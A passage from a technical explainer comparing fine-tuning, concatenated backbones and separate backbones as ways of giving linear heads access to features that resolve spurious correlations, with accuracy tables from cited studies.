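The changes dⱼ act as the head's weights. A ResNet-50 has 23.5 million weights, so it has 23.5 million of these derivative features, including its 2,048 ordinary ones. Light fine-tuning can therefore learn many more hypotheses than a head can, but it still can't learn a rule with an exclusive-or pattern in the derivatives.

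The linear approximation becomes inaccurate when weights change a lot relative to their starting values. For example, if a network multiplies the animal signal a by weights of 0.1 in two successive layers, the signal adds 0.01·a to the output. Raising both weights to 1 increases this to a, but the approximation predicts only 0.19·a because it omits the product of the two changes, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The approximation is least accurate for faint features that have to grow, which are the ones that would be needed for a neglected concept.

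Yang and colleagues cite research that found fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the pretrained ones. That makes the approximation reasonable for the network as a whole, but a few very small weights could still grow to many times their original size.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a case in which fine-tuning learns a feature absent from pretraining. The target is a sum of m + 1 ReLU neurons. The pretrained network has m of them, plus a spare neuron with tiny random weights. During fine-tuning, the output weights adapt almost instantly while the hidden weights change slowly.

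Under these conditions, each hidden neuron keeps its length and turns at a speed proportional to 1/length². A spare neuron a hundredth as long as the others turns about 10,000 times as fast, so it can turn to the missing direction before the pretrained neurons move much. The number of examples needed is proportional to the number of input coordinates and doesn't depend on m. A network that starts from random weights can't learn the whole target from that many examples.

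The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, perfectly learned pretrained features and a new feature orthogonal to them. It also assumes that the labels can't be explained without the new neuron. But completely correlated labels can be explained without the animal, so something else, such as the disagreement term in DivDis, would have to push the network to learn it.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

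Fine-tuning can also spoil features that the backbone already had. Suppose one feature equals 1 for cows and −1 for camels, both by day and by night, and the head's weight on it starts at zero. All the training images show animals by day, and the target output is 1 for a cow. With a frozen backbone, the weight rises to 1 and the head works as well at night as by day.

If the backbone can change as well, the head's weight and the daytime feature grow together until their product is 1. Gradient descent with very small steps ends with a weight of 0.79 and a daytime feature of 1.27. The night-time feature stays at 1 because no training image affected it, so the output for a cow at night is 0.79. This output still has the right sign, but when a network distorts many features by different amounts, the total can have the wrong sign.

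Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are nearly perfect, fine-tuning has a larger error than a linear head does on inputs unlike the training data. This holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help. They then compare the methods on six training sets and ten shifted test sets. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
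|---|---|---|
| Linear head on frozen features | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the head first works because a head that already fits the labels leaves the backbone with little to change. On animal photographs, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. With the head trained first, both distances were about 0.001. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the features more for images like the training data, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small, so uneven movement may not be the only cause of the seven-point loss.

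The advantage of freezing depends on how good the pretrained features are. With an older MoCo backbone, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% lower, fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on animal photographs from a shifted distribution, while a linear head on frozen features reached 66%. Fine-tuning also did better on two test sets that closely resembled the training data. If a backbone lacks the intended concept, fine-tuning is more useful, although it can still damage features that other parts of the task need.

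Starting from a trained head helps more with keeping a feature than with adding one. In Boursier and Flammarion's setting, this method leaves some error because the output weights of the existing features first settle on values that compensate for the missing one. The problem would probably be worse if the background were completely correlated with the labels, because the linear head would learn the background and fit the labels almost perfectly, leaving little gradient to change the backbone. Diversified heads might be a better starting point, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test that.

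### Joining several backbones

Another way to add features is to combine several frozen backbones. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022), Zhang and Bottou trained the same network several times with different random seeds and concatenated the resulting features. They argue that nothing in a single training run favors accumulating features that don't improve its training performance, so different runs may keep different features.

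The main comparison is between four ResNet-50s joined together and one wider ResNet-50 with as many parameters as the four combined. All the networks trained on ImageNet, and linear heads then learned each new task. In the hardest, iNaturalist, the task is to identify the species of plants and animals in photographs.

| Backbone | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
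| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One wide ResNet-50 | 93.9 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Four joined ResNet-50s | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |

The joined networks were barely better than the wide one on ImageNet but nine points better on iNaturalist. Yang and colleagues found another nine-point gain on iNaturalist when they limited total pretraining steps instead of parameters. One ResNet-50 trained for 450,000 steps scored 33.7%, four joined networks trained for 100,000 steps each scored 42.9%, and five trained for 80,000 steps each scored 46.2%. Pretraining the joined networks took no more compute, but using them takes four or five times as much, because every image passes through every network.

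Yang and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to the different features that each run learned. However, the four networks also give a linear head 8,192 features instead of 2,048, and the larger head could explain part of the improvement. The wide network is evidence against head size as the main explanation. It did slightly worse than the ordinary network on both new tasks, even though doubling a ResNet-50's width normally doubles its number of features.

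A linear head on the concatenated features of several backbones can express everything that a head on any one of them can. It can also combine features across backbones, for example by subtracting a background feature in one network from a mixed feature in another. But it can't recover a concept that all the networks lack. Networks that differ only in their seed share their data and training objective, and reward models pretrained with different seeds still made some of the same errors. Combining networks trained with different objectives, such as CLIP and DINOv2, seems more likely to supply a missing concept.

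Joining features from several networks can also make a head rely more on the spurious feature. Suppose all four networks represent the background with a feature of size 1, and only one also represents the animal, with a feature of the same size. A head can spread its weight on the background over four copies, which cuts the sum of squared weights to a quarter. Where animal and background always agree, training therefore favours the background more strongly than it would with only the network that represents both. Whitening the joined features on balanced unlabelled images would remove the benefit of the extra copies.

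### A separate backbone for each hypothesis

Benoit and colleagues found that the best backbone depends on the unlabelled data and that adding more hypotheses from the same backbone didn't help. These results suggest starting each hypothesis from a different pretrained backbone. D-BAT already trains separate networks, but in their experiments both networks started from the same pretrained weights.

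In the ideal case, one backbone represents only the background and another only the animal. A head on each then learns a different rule from the same ambiguous labels, without a disagreement term or unlabelled images. Real backbones overlap far more in what they represent. If both represent the background prominently, both heads will probably learn to use it unless something makes them learn different rules.

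Training a separate linear head on each backbone allows fewer unintended rules than training one head on their joined features. With four backbones of two features each and ten images in general position, a linear head on one backbone can produce 92 of the 1,024 possible labellings, so four separate heads can produce at most 368 between them. A head on all eight features can produce 1,022. Joining the features of four ResNet-50s raises the number of images that a linear head can label in every possible way from 2,049 to 8,193, which is more images than the Waterbirds training set contains.

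### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cost | What it can add | New ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening or orthogonal projection | Very low | No new rules, but easier access to weak features | None |
| Hidden layer or attention in the head | Low, though attention needs more storage | Concepts present but not linearly decodable | Moderate to large, depending on the head's size |
| Light fine-tuning | Repeated passes through the whole network | Rules that are linear in the network's derivatives | Large |
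| Full fine-tuning | As above, often with more steps | New features, if the training objective rewards them | Largest |
| Joined backbones | One pass per backbone for each image | Features that any of the backbones has, and combinations of them | Grows quickly with the total number of features |
| One backbone per hypothesis | One pass per backbone for each image while comparing the heads | Rules that a single one of the backbones supports | Grows roughly in proportion to the number of backbones |

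With joined or separate backbones, the experimenter can still store the features, which is the main saving from freezing them. If the backbones are separate, the experimenter can also discard all but the one used by the chosen head. Fine-tuning loses the saving from stored features, and each separately fine-tuned hypothesis needs its own copy of the network.

Choosing a head takes surprisingly few extra labels when there is new ambiguity. By Lee and colleagues' formula for random labels, with a gap of 0.5 in error rates, picking the best of 1,000 heads takes 85 labels, compared with 36 for two heads. If the gap is 0.1, as it might be among so many heads, picking the best of 1,000 takes about 2,100. Training is harder because it has to find the intended rule among vastly more than 1,000 that fit the same labels.
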